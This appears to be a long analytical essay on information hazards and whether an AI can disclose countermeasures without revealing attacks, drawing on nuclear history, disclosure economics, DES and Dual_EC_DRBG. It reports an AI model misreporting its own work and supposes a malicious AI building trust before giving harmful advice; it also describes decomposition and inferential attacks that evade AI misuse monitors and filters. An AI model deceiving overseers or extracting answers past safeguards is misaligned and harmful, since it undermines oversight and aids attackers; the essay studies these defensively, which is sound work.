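The Soviet response to Hiroshima was still enormous. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov had asked Stalin for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. According to Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, the project became a high-priority industrial effort after the bombing, with a special committee set up on 20 August. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, many of them mining uranium.

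It's impossible to tell from the history how much learning that a bomb was possible contributed to the Soviet crash programme and its success. Stalin's agents had already told him about the American project, and had even reported an expected date for its first test. Hiroshima showed that the weapon worked and was more destructive than the Soviets had anticipated, but it also gave Stalin a political reason to hurry, because he feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the post-war settlement. Peierls counted knowing that the bomb would work as an advantage for the Soviet scientists, but they also had stolen designs and an official American account of the project. They took four years from the start of the crash programme to their first test, about as long as the Americans had taken, though they were working in a country ruined by war.

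A smaller episode comes closer to isolating the effect. The British had interned Germany's leading nuclear physicists in a country house, Farm Hall, and were secretly recording them. When the six o'clock news reported the bomb, Werner Heisenberg didn't believe it. After the nine o'clock news, the group accepted the report and began discussing how much material such a bomb would need. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to replicate it, and within three hours the discussion at Farm Hall had moved from whether the bomb was real to how it could be made. Heisenberg was still unclear about the answer, so learning that a bomb was possible didn't replace the work of figuring out how to build one.

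### A warning with the wrong audience

Warnings can also direct attention. In a message to a colleague about biological and chemical weapons on 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy, he explained, kept worrying aloud about how simple such weapons were to make from materials that anyone could get. Pita and Gunaratna (2009), who quote the message in *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, suggest that he may have meant the US defence secretary, William Cohen. In 1997 Cohen had held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington.

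This is probably the most direct evidence of an attention hazard found so far, but it is one man's account of his own motives. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Al-Qaeda had also included a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the structure it adopted in the early 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "only became aware".

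The programme that followed had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist could not obtain the microbe he needed, and his successor had to abandon the laboratory when American-led forces attacked Afghanistan in 2001. A US commission later concluded that the work was further ahead than intelligence agencies had estimated, but Pita and Gunaratna describe a group that lacked the necessary specialists. The warnings gave the group a motive but not the skill to act on it. Similar warnings would be more dangerous in the case of the medical AI, because the attack it knows about needs little skill. To explain why its treatment was urgent, the AI would have to say almost exactly what caught al-Zawahiri's attention.

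### Why people read silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out what buyers should conclude when a seller who knows a product's quality says nothing about it. Suppose five people are selling cars worth £1,000, £2,000, £3,000, £4,000 and £5,000. Each seller can prove the car's value at no cost or stay silent, but can't lie. If everyone stays silent, buyers offer the average, £3,000. The owners of the two best cars do better by proving their cars' value. The average of the remaining cars is then £2,000, so the owner of the £3,000 car speaks up as well, and then the owner of the £2,000 car. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only the owner of the worst car with no reason to speak, so buyers can infer from that owner's silence that the car is worth £1,000.

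Suppose people ask an AI whether anyone could poison a city with materials from ordinary shops. If the AI says no whenever that is true, a refusal reveals that the answer is yes. An honest AI gives away more by refusing than a dishonest one does, because people can rely on its "no" and will notice when they don't get it, whereas a liar's "no" would have told them little anyway. Refusing to explain can also reveal a secret. If an AI gives its reasons for 999 health recommendations and declines to give them for one more, anyone looking for a secret will know to investigate that one first.

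Some companies have deliberately used silence to give information away. The discussion website Reddit said in its 2014 transparency report that it had never received a classified request for information about its users. It left that statement out of its 2015 report. Reddit's chief executive wouldn't discuss the omission, and readers concluded that the company had received such a request.

Most people are less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, describes laboratory games in which players who received no report from a better-informed partner tended to guess too favourably about what the partner was hiding. This is limited comfort for someone with a dangerous secret, because it takes only one capable attacker to notice what a refusal gives away.

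### When the holder may know nothing

In 1985, the accounting theorist Ronald Dye described how unravelling can fail. Unravelling assumes that everybody knows the silent party has information. If a company's managers might have nothing to report, and can't prove that they have nothing, investors can't tell whether silence means ignorance or bad news, so managers with bad news can hide it by staying silent.

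The amount of cover depends on how likely the AI is to have investigated. Call this chance *k*, and keep the attacker's initial estimate at 5 per cent. If the AI announces every danger that it has ruled out and otherwise stays silent, the chance of danger after a silence is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − *k*))

When *k* is 50 per cent, this comes to 9.5 per cent, and the attacker from the first example still won't search. The search becomes worthwhile once *k* reaches about 77 per cent, and it is well worth starting when *k* is 90 per cent, which gives 34 per cent. Dye's argument therefore works better for a modestly capable AI than for a very capable one, because people would reasonably assume that a system that had worked through most of chemistry had looked into mass poisoning along the way.

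Honesty also removes some of this ambiguity. Dye's managers can't prove their ignorance, but an AI with a reputation for truthfulness can say "I don't know" and be believed. If it says so whenever that is true, its refusals again indicate what it does know. To keep them ambiguous, it would have to give the same non-answer when it knows nothing. Its users would then lose useful information, because they often need to know whether anyone has examined a risk.

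### Neither confirm nor deny

Governments have turned that non-answer into a policy. In 1975 the press revealed that the CIA had used a ship called the *Glomar Explorer* to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the CIA's efforts to suppress the story, the agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having any. American officials still call such a reply a Glomar response.

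A standard refusal protects a secret only if officials also give it when there is no secret. Suppose that five questions in every 100 touch on a real danger, and the AI refuses all five. To keep an attacker from putting the chance that a refused question is dangerous at 19 per cent or more, the AI must also refuse at least 22 of the 95 harmless questions. These must be the same questions every time, because otherwise an attacker could repeat a harmless question until the AI answered it. Refusing all 100 is simpler and safer, because the attacker's estimate stays at 5 per cent when the AI would refuse either way.

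That protection also disadvantages people who mean no harm. For decades the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. The policy may have kept enemies uncertain, but it also withheld the information from allies. In 1985 New Zealand, an ally that did not admit nuclear-armed ships, turned away the destroyer *Buchanan* because it couldn't establish that the ship carried no nuclear weapons. The United States suspended its defence commitments to New Zealand the following year.

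An AI's users would run into the same problem with more ordinary questions. A parent who asks whether two cleaning products are dangerous together needs an answer immediately. If the AI refuses all questions about poisons, it will endanger people like this every day to protect a secret that may not exist. If it refuses only questions about one chemical, it reveals which chemical is sensitive. A sensible boundary is somewhere in between, perhaps around methods of harming many people at once, and the AI or its developer has to set it before there is anything to hide. Developers already train their systems to refuse some questions about biology and chemistry, so a new refusal in those areas would stand out less.

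The AI must also keep to the boundary when breaking it would be convenient. If it calms a false rumour once by saying that a feared attack is impossible, people will expect the same reassurance next time. Enforcing the boundary conspicuously also causes trouble. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it.

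Even a consistent refusal to explain doesn't warn people about the threat. Hospitals won't stock a treatment for a threat that nobody is allowed to confirm, and a government is unlikely to pay for a defence against it. The policy therefore suits dangers without a usable countermeasure better than the medical AI's case, where there is a treatment that people need to take.

### Regular dates and mixed releases

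The AI may be able to release the treatment without showing that anything has happened if it releases treatments on a fixed schedule. Since 2003 Microsoft has published most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Outsiders learn nothing from the date, because Microsoft would have released something that day anyway. If it publishes an emergency fix on any other day, everyone can tell that something is wrong.

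A company that finds a flaw just after a release may have to hold back the fix for up to five weeks. In the 1,024-component example, waiting that long is fairly safe against the slow attacker but reckless against the one who can search the whole program in 11 days. If criminals are already using the flaw, its existence is no longer secret, and the company should release the fix at once.

Manufacturers also change the composition of influenza vaccines every year, so nobody takes a change as a sign of an emergency. If the annual vaccine also protected against another threat, the routine update would hide the urgency, but regulators and doctors would still need to know about the added ingredient. As with bundled software repairs, an honest AI could use this approach only if it didn't present the ordinary benefits as the whole reason for the change.

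The larger drawback of a routine notice is that fewer people act on it. Suppose an urgent appeal would persuade 80 per cent of people to take a treatment that prevents 90 per cent of the harm, while a routine notice would persuade 40 per cent. The appeal leaves 28 per cent of the harm and the notice leaves 64 per cent. The notice is then better only if the appeal would make attackers more than about 2.3 times as likely to find the method. An appeal could easily do that to people who had never thought of looking, as the existence calculation shows. It would change very little for a group that is already searching, and in that case the AI should raise the alarm. Much depends on which kind of attacker is more common, and the AI may have no way to find out.

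### When attention deters

Attention can discourage attackers as well as help them. In *On the Disclosure of Defensive Posture* (2025), Kyle Hunt and colleagues tested how 975 people responded to announcements about security. Richter describes the set-up in *New study provides insights for counterterrorism management* (2025). Participants played pirates who wanted to steal treasure from two beaches, and a queen told them which beaches she had defended. They knew that she might be lying. They then reported where they thought the defences were and chose to attack one beach or neither, with money depending on the outcome.

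Participants tended to attack the beach they thought was undefended, so when the queen announced one defence, she partly moved the danger to the other beach. But when they believed she had defended both, they were more likely to stay at home, even if the belief was false. They also drew conclusions from her silence. When they knew she valued one beach much more, they believed more strongly that she had defended it, even if she announced extra security only at the other.

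Volunteers playing for treasure may behave differently from terrorists, and real attackers have more than three options. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018) lists several others, including changing tactics, hiding, attacking the defence itself and tolerating its effects. Someone deterred from using one poison, for example, might look for another.

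An announcement that reveals an attack and its countermeasure together encourages a rational attacker by confirming that a flaw exists, but discourages them by reducing the reward. In the 1,024-component example, an attacker certain that a flaw exists would spend 512.5 days searching for a reward worth 5,000 days. If the countermeasure removes 72 per cent of the damage, as the treatment did in the earlier example, and the reward falls in proportion, success is still worth 1,400 days, so the attacker goes ahead. The countermeasure would have to remove about 90 per cent of the reward before the search stopped being worthwhile.

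A discloser can get some of the deterrence without giving the attacker that certainty. A health service could announce every year that its ambulances carry antidotes to a wide range of poisons. A would-be poisoner would learn that an attack had become less likely to succeed, but not that anyone had found a new way to poison people.

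## What can be pieced together from an AI's partial answers?

Even if an AI's refusals reveal nothing, its answers to other questions might. The editors who left a gene sequence out of the botulinum papers could read the whole text and decide once what to print. An AI that talks to millions of people has to decide what to withhold in every reply. Its users choose the questions, adapt them to earlier answers, and may combine what they learn without the AI knowing.

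Suppose the medical AI's poison is one of 1,024 common substances, and each harmless-looking answer about the treatment lets someone rule out half of those that remain. One answer leaves 512 candidates, but ten leave only the poison. The point where the AI stops explaining also suggests which detail matters, and a patient questioner can find that point by asking for slightly more detail each time.

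### Adding up the leaks

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. Most research on AI misuse concerns jailbreaks, which trick a model into producing a forbidden answer. The paper describes an "inferential adversary", who works out the forbidden answer from replies that break no rule, so making the model harder to trick doesn't stop them.

Their measure, impermissible information leakage, compares the adversary's confidence in the dangerous answer before and after the conversation:

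leak = *after* × log(*after* / *before*)

A rise in the adversary's confidence from 10 to 90 per cent counts as a leak of about 2.9 bits. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent is also ninefold but counts as only 0.03 bits, because that confidence is still very low. Unlike mutual information, the measure ignores replies that make the adversary more confident in a harmless conclusion.

Researchers tested this idea by giving a small AI model questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. The small model could consult a larger one protected by safety filters. When it asked related, innocent-looking questions, it extracted a little over twice as much information about the biology answers as when it tried a standard jailbreak, and it set off the filters less often. The chemistry result was less clear because one of the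 two comparisons could easily have been chance. The test also requires only choosing among four options, which is far easier than assembling a method that works.

### The price of a guarantee

Glukhov and colleagues propose a safety condition under which the expected leak from any *k* questions must stay within a set limit, whatever the attacker believed beforehand. If each answer leaks at most ε, *k* answers leak at most *k* × ε, plus an extra amount when answers reveal more together than separately. A coded message and its key are an extreme case, since neither reveals anything alone.

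One simple defence gives the real answer with a fixed probability and a blank reply otherwise. If the most revealing answer would leak half a bit of information, answers don't reinforce one another, and the developer wants no more than 1 bit to leak over 100 questions, the AI can answer only two of them on average. The blanks fall at random, so they don't reveal where the secret lies, but honest people asking about the same subject also lose 98 per cent of their answers. If a million people ask one question each and might pool the replies, the AI can still answer only two of the million questions on average.

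A cleverer defence could choose which answers to withhold, but another of their results limits every defence of this kind. Honest users can learn a lot only if their questions have little to do with the attacker's, or if the replies make the attacker more confident of something harmless. Staff on a poisons hotline ask about much the same things as a poisoner, so they would lose the most information. An honest AI could not persuade the attacker of a harmless but false answer, because that would be lying.

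*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) extends this approach to the number of questions an attacker needs to uncover a hidden fact. The minimum is log(1/*error*) divided by the bits each reply leaks, where *error* is the attacker's chance of ending up wrong. The formula also covers an attacker probing the boundary between answers and refusals, because the hidden fact can be whatever determines which one the AI gives. Cutting the leak per reply to a tenth raises the minimum tenfold, which would seriously hinder one person typing questions by hand but not a program using many accounts.

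The secret may also affect unrelated answers. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an adversary who learns from a public model how a hidden yes-or-no fact changes the model's ordinary writing, then questions a copy that holds the fact. An AI that knew about the poison might need to check that its advice on other matters hadn't shifted.

Current models are not good at controlling what they reveal. *SNEAK* (2026) tested whether models could write messages that let an ally identify a secret without revealing it to an eavesdropper. Messages that helped the ally more also tended to help the eavesdropper more, and no model consistently helped the ally a lot while leaking little.

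### Who is combining the answers?

A monitor that examined all of an attacker's questions together might detect their overall purpose. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looks for harmful patterns across separate conversations, and found that attackers who split up their questions could still often evade it.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, explain why a better monitor may not be enough. A service can't distinguish three strangers who each ask one question from one person who asks the same three questions through unconnected accounts. The two cases differ only in what happens to the answers afterwards, which even a perfect analysis of the questions can't reveal. Any rule that stops the attacker therefore also blocks the strangers.

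If honest people who need this information use established accounts, an attacker's new accounts stand out. But that advantage disappears once attackers can retry and learn from which requests the service blocks. Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 computing tasks that AI models refuse to do when asked directly. They allowed each defence to block at most 1 per cent of honest requests for the same work and 0.5 per cent of unrelated requests. Every defence either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded on the first attempt at least 99 per cent of the time.

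Those limits allow few false alarms, and a developer guarding against mass poisoning might accept many more. Reliable identity checks would also help, as they do for DNA orders, but they suit a service for a few laboratories better than one for the public. Checks on one service's users also can't prevent people from combining its answers with other sources. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmless answers from a well-guarded model helped weaker open models close about 40 per cent of the gap with an unrestricted model in hazardous chemistry.

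An AI that withholds one known attack has an advantage over an ordinary monitor because it has a specific aim to guard against. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that nobody can list every harmful aim in advance. The AI can judge each reply by how much closer it would bring someone to S, but it would also have to refuse some harmless questions so that its refusals didn't reveal the route to S.

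### From flat refusals to safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models to either answer a question fully or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this could fail in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked o3 for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition in two wordings, one neutral and one that sounded more suspicious. It fully answered the first and refused the second, so anyone who was refused could rephrase the question.

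For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to "safe completions", which depend on what the answer contains. The model learns to choose among three kinds of reply:

- a full answer, if the request is harmless
- general guidance without operational detail, if a full answer could help someone do harm
- a refusal with a brief reason and safer alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe

During training, each reply's reward is its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, so a plainly dangerous reply gets nothing however helpful it is. OpenAI's policy is now based on whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, the model may outline how car thieves commonly work but may not give targeted instructions. Yuan and colleagues note that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had reported a similar preference for more helpful replies that stay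 within policy.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, and its safe replies were more helpful. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

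The two models differ in many other ways, so OpenAI also trained a pair that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model did better on ambiguous requests and about as well on malicious ones overall, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. OpenAI was testing its own product, and an AI did most of the grading. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also rated GPT-5 safer than o3, by 90 per cent to 85.

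A safe completion resembles asymmetric disclosure on a small scale, because people get protective advice without the dangerous specifics. But both the training and the tests score one reply at a time, so they don't measure what someone could assemble from a hundred replies. Partial answers may make assembling that information easier, since a flat refusal gives an attacker nothing to collect. They also show more precisely what is being withheld. If an AI explains nine steps of a process in detail and becomes vague about the tenth, an attacker learns which step to investigate.

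### Can training separate attack from defence?

A model can't reveal information it never learned. If dangerous knowledge could be separated from useful knowledge, a separate model that had learned only about the treatment could answer the public's questions in place of the AI that discovered the poison. Researchers have tested part of this idea by removing dangerous subjects from a model's training text.

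O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Their strict filter discarded any document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent from a shorter final stage. A lighter version used a second program to review the documents flagged in the final stage and restore some of them. The researchers then tested the models on two versions of the WMDP biology test, one of which presented each answer option separately so that the model couldn't compare them. Random guessing would give a score of about 25 per cent on either version.

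| Training text | Biology hazards, options shown | Biology hazards, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Lighter filter in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The strict filter eliminated the unfiltered model's entire advantage over guessing when the answer options were hidden, but only about 42 per cent of it when they were shown. Some of the remaining advantage may have come from skill at multiple-choice tests.

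Average general ability hardly changed, but that average covers common sense, reading and a wide range of school and university subjects, so it reveals little about neighbouring biology. The list of banned terms included "inactivated vaccine", "virological surveillance" and "antimicrobial surfaces", which all belong to defence. In a test on varied documents, only 44 per cent of those the list flagged were about the hazardous subjects, a drawback that *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also criticises. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their questions on harmless biology because it overlapped too much with the hazards, which is evidence that the two are hard to separate.

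Supplying documents at the time of use largely undid the filter. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write new questions based on 1,000 scientific abstracts, then gave the models the abstract containing each answer. The filtered models did well, even though they had never learned the subject. Further training that disrupts the model's handling of dangerous topics prevented this, but it failed when attackers also retrained the model. So a public model that had never learned about the poison could still help someone who supplied the right papers. A company could also use this ability for protection, by giving the missing documents only to trusted users.

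Retraining can also restore what the filter removed. The filtered models resisted it for up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, over ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. Collecting the text may be the greater obstacle. If only one AI knew of an attack, there would be no text about it to collect, though there would be text on closely related subjects.

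Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models of up to 3 billion parameters. Larger models normally predict the effects of mutations better. Without the viral data, the gain from size was only 36 per cent as large as with the full data for viral proteins, with a wide margin of error, and 99 per cent as large for other proteins. Removing the data therefore had a more selective effect in larger models. But retraining on the missing proteins restored most of the lost ability for less than $80, and most of the relevant sequences are public.

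These filters only separate one subject from another, whereas asymmetric disclosure requires separating attack from defence within a subject. Vaccine designers and weapon-makers both have to predict how viral proteins will behave, so the filter hinders both.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual words and phrases from training data, rather than whole documents, to try to delete medical knowledge while keeping related biology. *DETER* (2026), which trains models to suppress medical knowledge, found that targeting only the medical words did less damage to biology than targeting whole documents, but made the medical knowledge easier to restore. The biology that remained may have helped the model relearn it.

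*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on dangerous subjects but storing each in a removable part. A company could then serve trusted virologists a version with the virology part and everyone else a version without it. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a part worked nearly as well as never training on its subject. This would suit the DNA companies and their vetted customers, but it would do less for the medical AI, because its treatment has to reach everybody, including people whose questions about side effects only the missing part could answer.

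## Why trust a countermeasure that comes without an explanation?

If an AI releases a treatment and won't say what it is for, people have to decide whether to take it anyway. Users of two American encryption standards faced a similar decision. The National Security Agency (NSA) was involved in both, and both contained unexplained numbers. The numbers in one standard protected against a secret attack technique, while those in the other could let whoever had produced them read other people's messages.

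### The DES tables

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and a central computer. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The government published every step, including eight tables that each turn six bits into four. The cipher would be trivial to break without good tables, but nobody explained how IBM had chosen the entries.

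Critics suspected that NSA had used the tables to build in a trapdoor. Experts at a workshop in September 1976 thought the cipher sound, but some complained that they couldn't assess it fully without the design criteria. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), IBM replied that NSA's tests had revealed sensitive information and that NSA had asked IBM not to discuss this publicly. The committee concluded that NSA had not tampered with the design. Its full study was classified, so outsiders had to trust that conclusion too.

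The real reason emerged around 1990, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The machine mixes both messages with the same secret key, so the key cancels out of the difference between them, and the attacker knows how the two inputs to a table differ. If the table turns that difference into a particular output difference unusually often, the attacker can predict how the pair will differ in the next round of scrambling. If the predictions hold through enough rounds, the attacker can work out part of the key.

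Coppersmith, who had been on IBM's team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew of this attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. For any input difference there are 32 possible pairs of inputs, and IBM allowed no more than eight of them to produce the same output difference. The best pattern left to an attacker holds about once in 234 tries over two rounds, and about once in 160 trillion over the 12 rounds that matter. Biham and Shamir's attack therefore needs about that many chosen messages, far more than anyone could get a bank's machine to encrypt.

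IBM kept the criteria secret after discussions with NSA, because they would have revealed an attack that works against many ciphers. DES was therefore a case of asymmetric disclosure, and it worked for the tables. Accounts differ over who deserves the credit. Coppersmith describes the tables as IBM's work, and the Senate committee wrote that NSA "indirectly assisted". But Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes Dickie George, technical director of NSA's information assurance directorate, as saying "We had to change the S-boxes" (the tables).

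Outsiders could not have worked out in 1977 that the tables were safe. Martin Hellman and colleagues at Stanford had deduced several of the rules from the tables in 1976, so outsiders knew the entries weren't random, but a trapdoor would also have required carefully chosen entries.

The secret criteria were good but incomplete. Coppersmith recalls that they lacked a rule that would have made DES more resistant to linear cryptanalysis, a related attack that Mitsuru Matsui discovered later. That attack was not a practical threat to DES either, but if the criteria had been public, outsiders might have suggested the missing rule years earlier.

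### The short key

The key of only 56 bits did weaken DES, and anyone could see that. NSA had wanted 48 bits and IBM had started from 64, so the compromise left 1/256 as many keys to try as IBM's original length. The Senate committee said that NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient".

Outsiders could object without knowing any secrets. At a workshop in August 1976, most participants thought that a machine costing $10 million to $12 million could try every DES key in six months to ten years, though building it might take up to ten years. Most scientists the committee consulted considered DES adequate for at least five to ten years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours.

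NSA thus helped protect DES from a clever attack but left it more exposed to one that required expensive computers, which suited an agency with a large budget for them. To tell whether NSA was helping or harming them, people would have had to consider each part of the cipher separately.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs a supply of unpredictable numbers, which it usually makes by stretching a short random seed into a long stream. In June 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the bureau that adopted DES, published a standard that included a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and keeps a secret number, *s*. At each step it does two things:

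- It outputs most of the first coordinate of *s* × *Q*.
- It replaces *s* with the first coordinate of *s* × *P*.

Some number *d* must exist for which *P* = *d* × *Q*. Somebody who knows *d* can take one output, recover *s* × *Q*, and multiply it by *d*:

*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

That gives the generator's next secret number, and so every later output, including the keys that protect people's messages. Nobody can feasibly calculate *d* from *P* and *Q*, but anyone who created one point by multiplying the other would know *d*. Shumow and Ferguson's *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* pointed this out in August 2007 and noted that the standard did not say where *Q* had come from.

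Outsiders could now prove that a set of secret numbers would work as a master key to the generator, but not that anyone had them. In response to *Is there a backdoor in NIST's SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?* (2007), one person called the news appalling and another doubted that there was a back door. NIST wrote that it had "no evidence" that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the generator in the standard.

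*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs what insiders knew. Ferguson reported the problem to an American standards committee in 2005, and NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". In September 2013, newspapers reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. That December, Reuters reported that NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the preferred generator in its software. George said in 2014 that NSA had wanted the generator for its own use and had expected nobody else to choose something so slow, but this is hard to reconcile with the payment to RSA.

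The real *d* has never become public, so nobody outside the agency can show that NSA used it. But Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers replaced the points in several products with points whose *d* they knew. They could then break into encrypted web connections with a small cluster of computers, taking from a few seconds to about three hours.

Cautious users could reject Dual_EC_DRBG without deciding what NSA's motives were. It was thousands of times slower than its rivals, and researchers had shown in 2006 that its output was slightly biased. Better generators were available, so users lost almost nothing by refusing it. Refusing DES would have been harder in 1977, because the government had found only one workable candidate.

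### One answer, three possibilities

An unexplained countermeasure may be sound, may contain an honest mistake, or may be designed to serve some other purpose. A supplier could say "I cannot tell you why" in any of these cases. IBM gave roughly that answer about the DES tables, as did NSA about the points in Dual_EC_DRBG. The team that withheld the botulinum sequence also had sincere security reasons, but wrongly believed that no existing antitoxin worked.

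The refusal can even be evidence against the supplier. Suppose that 1 in 100 of a supplier's designs secretly serve its own interests, and that it never explains those. If it also refuses to explain 1 in 100 of its honest designs, about half of its unexplained designs are self-serving. If it refuses to explain a fifth of its honest designs, only about 5 per cent of the unexplained ones are. An AI that explains nearly everything would therefore give people more reason to worry when it refuses than an AI that refuses often.

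An explanation can be true and still leave out what matters, so demanding one doesn't solve the problem. In March 2007 NIST added a step to Dual_EC_DRBG. The official reason was to limit the damage if somebody stole the generator's secret number, and the step did help with that. But it also made the back door work in many cases where it had previously failed.

### Constants from a public rule

A supplier can sometimes show that it had no opportunity to cheat. NIST could have produced *Q* by a public rule, such as hashing a well-known phrase and turning the result into a point on the curve. Anyone could have repeated the calculation, and even the person who picked the phrase would not have known *d*. In October 2004 a NIST cryptographer, John Kelsey, asked where *Q* came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied in an email made public only in 2014 that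 *Q* could have come from such a rule, but that NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and forbidden him to discuss it publicly.

Letting users generate their own points would also have worked. The standard explained how to do this but advised against it, and products that used other points could not get government certification.

Whoever chooses a public rule for generating curves can still manipulate the result. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analyses an attacker who knows of a secret weakness in some curves and tries acceptable-looking rules until one produces a weak curve. Suppose one curve in a million has the weakness, and the rule involves six decisions with ten reasonable options each, such as which phrase or which hash function to use. That gives a million possible rules, and a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them produces a weak curve. Public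 rules therefore work best when the public leaves the designer very few decisions.

A public rule that stops a supplier from secretly weakening a design also stops it from secretly strengthening it. Such a rule would not have helped with the DES tables, which were strong because IBM had selected them. Publishing the selection rules would have pointed to differential cryptanalysis.

Most of an AI's countermeasures would be more like the tables. The medical AI can't derive a drug from a famous phrase, because only certain molecules work. It could choose which towns receive the drug first by public lottery, which would rule out favouritism but wouldn't show what the drug does.

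### The case for relying on an AI

An AI might earn trust through its record. If 1 in 100 of its unexplained recommendations were harmful, later checks of 300 of them would find no harm only about 5 per cent of the time. A harm-free record of that length would be good evidence against frequent mistakes.

A good track record is weaker evidence about motives. By 2006 outsiders had confirmed that the DES tables were sound and had found a good reason for NSA's unexplained change from SHA-0 to SHA-1. Somebody who judged the agency by those two cases would have accepted Dual_EC_DRBG, which was still in NIST's standard when George assured cryptographers in 2011 that NSA had hidden nothing in DES. An AI with bad aims might likewise give excellent advice until it could gain a lot by giving bad advice.

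Defenders of relying on unexplained countermeasures could answer that NSA had an obvious conflict of interest, since reading other people's messages is part of its job. A supplier's track record counts for more when the supplier has nothing to gain from cheating. But people may not know an AI's goals even as roughly as they know NSA's, so they may be unable to tell whether it has a similar conflict.

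The more pressing argument is that if an attack is months away, insisting on an explanation could lead to more deaths than trusting the AI. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the medical AI's warning is true, and that the attack would kill a million people. A treatment that prevents 72 per cent of the harm would save 72,000 lives on average. But if a malicious AI would design the treatment to kill 10 million of the people who took it, a 0.72 per cent chance that the AI is malicious would cancel the whole benefit. Urgency justifies taking an unexplained treatment only if people already have good reason to think malice very unlikely, and a malicious AI would also claim that the treatment was urgent.

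A government usually has options between treating everyone immediately and doing nothing. It could manufacture and store the treatment while outsiders test it, then decide whether to use it. That would reduce the risk from a bad treatment at modest cost, though it wouldn't help if people had to take the treatment before anyone knew an attack was coming.

### The case against

Nobody can yet verify an advanced AI's goals, and recent evidence suggests that AI systems misreport what they do. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*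 adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks, so greater ability apparently doesn't guarantee more honest reporting.

These are press accounts of a company's internal tests, so outsiders don't know how often or how seriously the model misled anyone. Misreporting a task is also very different from plotting against the people who assigned it. The case still matters because anyone who takes an unexplained treatment relies on the AI's report of its own work. Unlike OpenAI's testers, patients couldn't compare that report with what the AI did.

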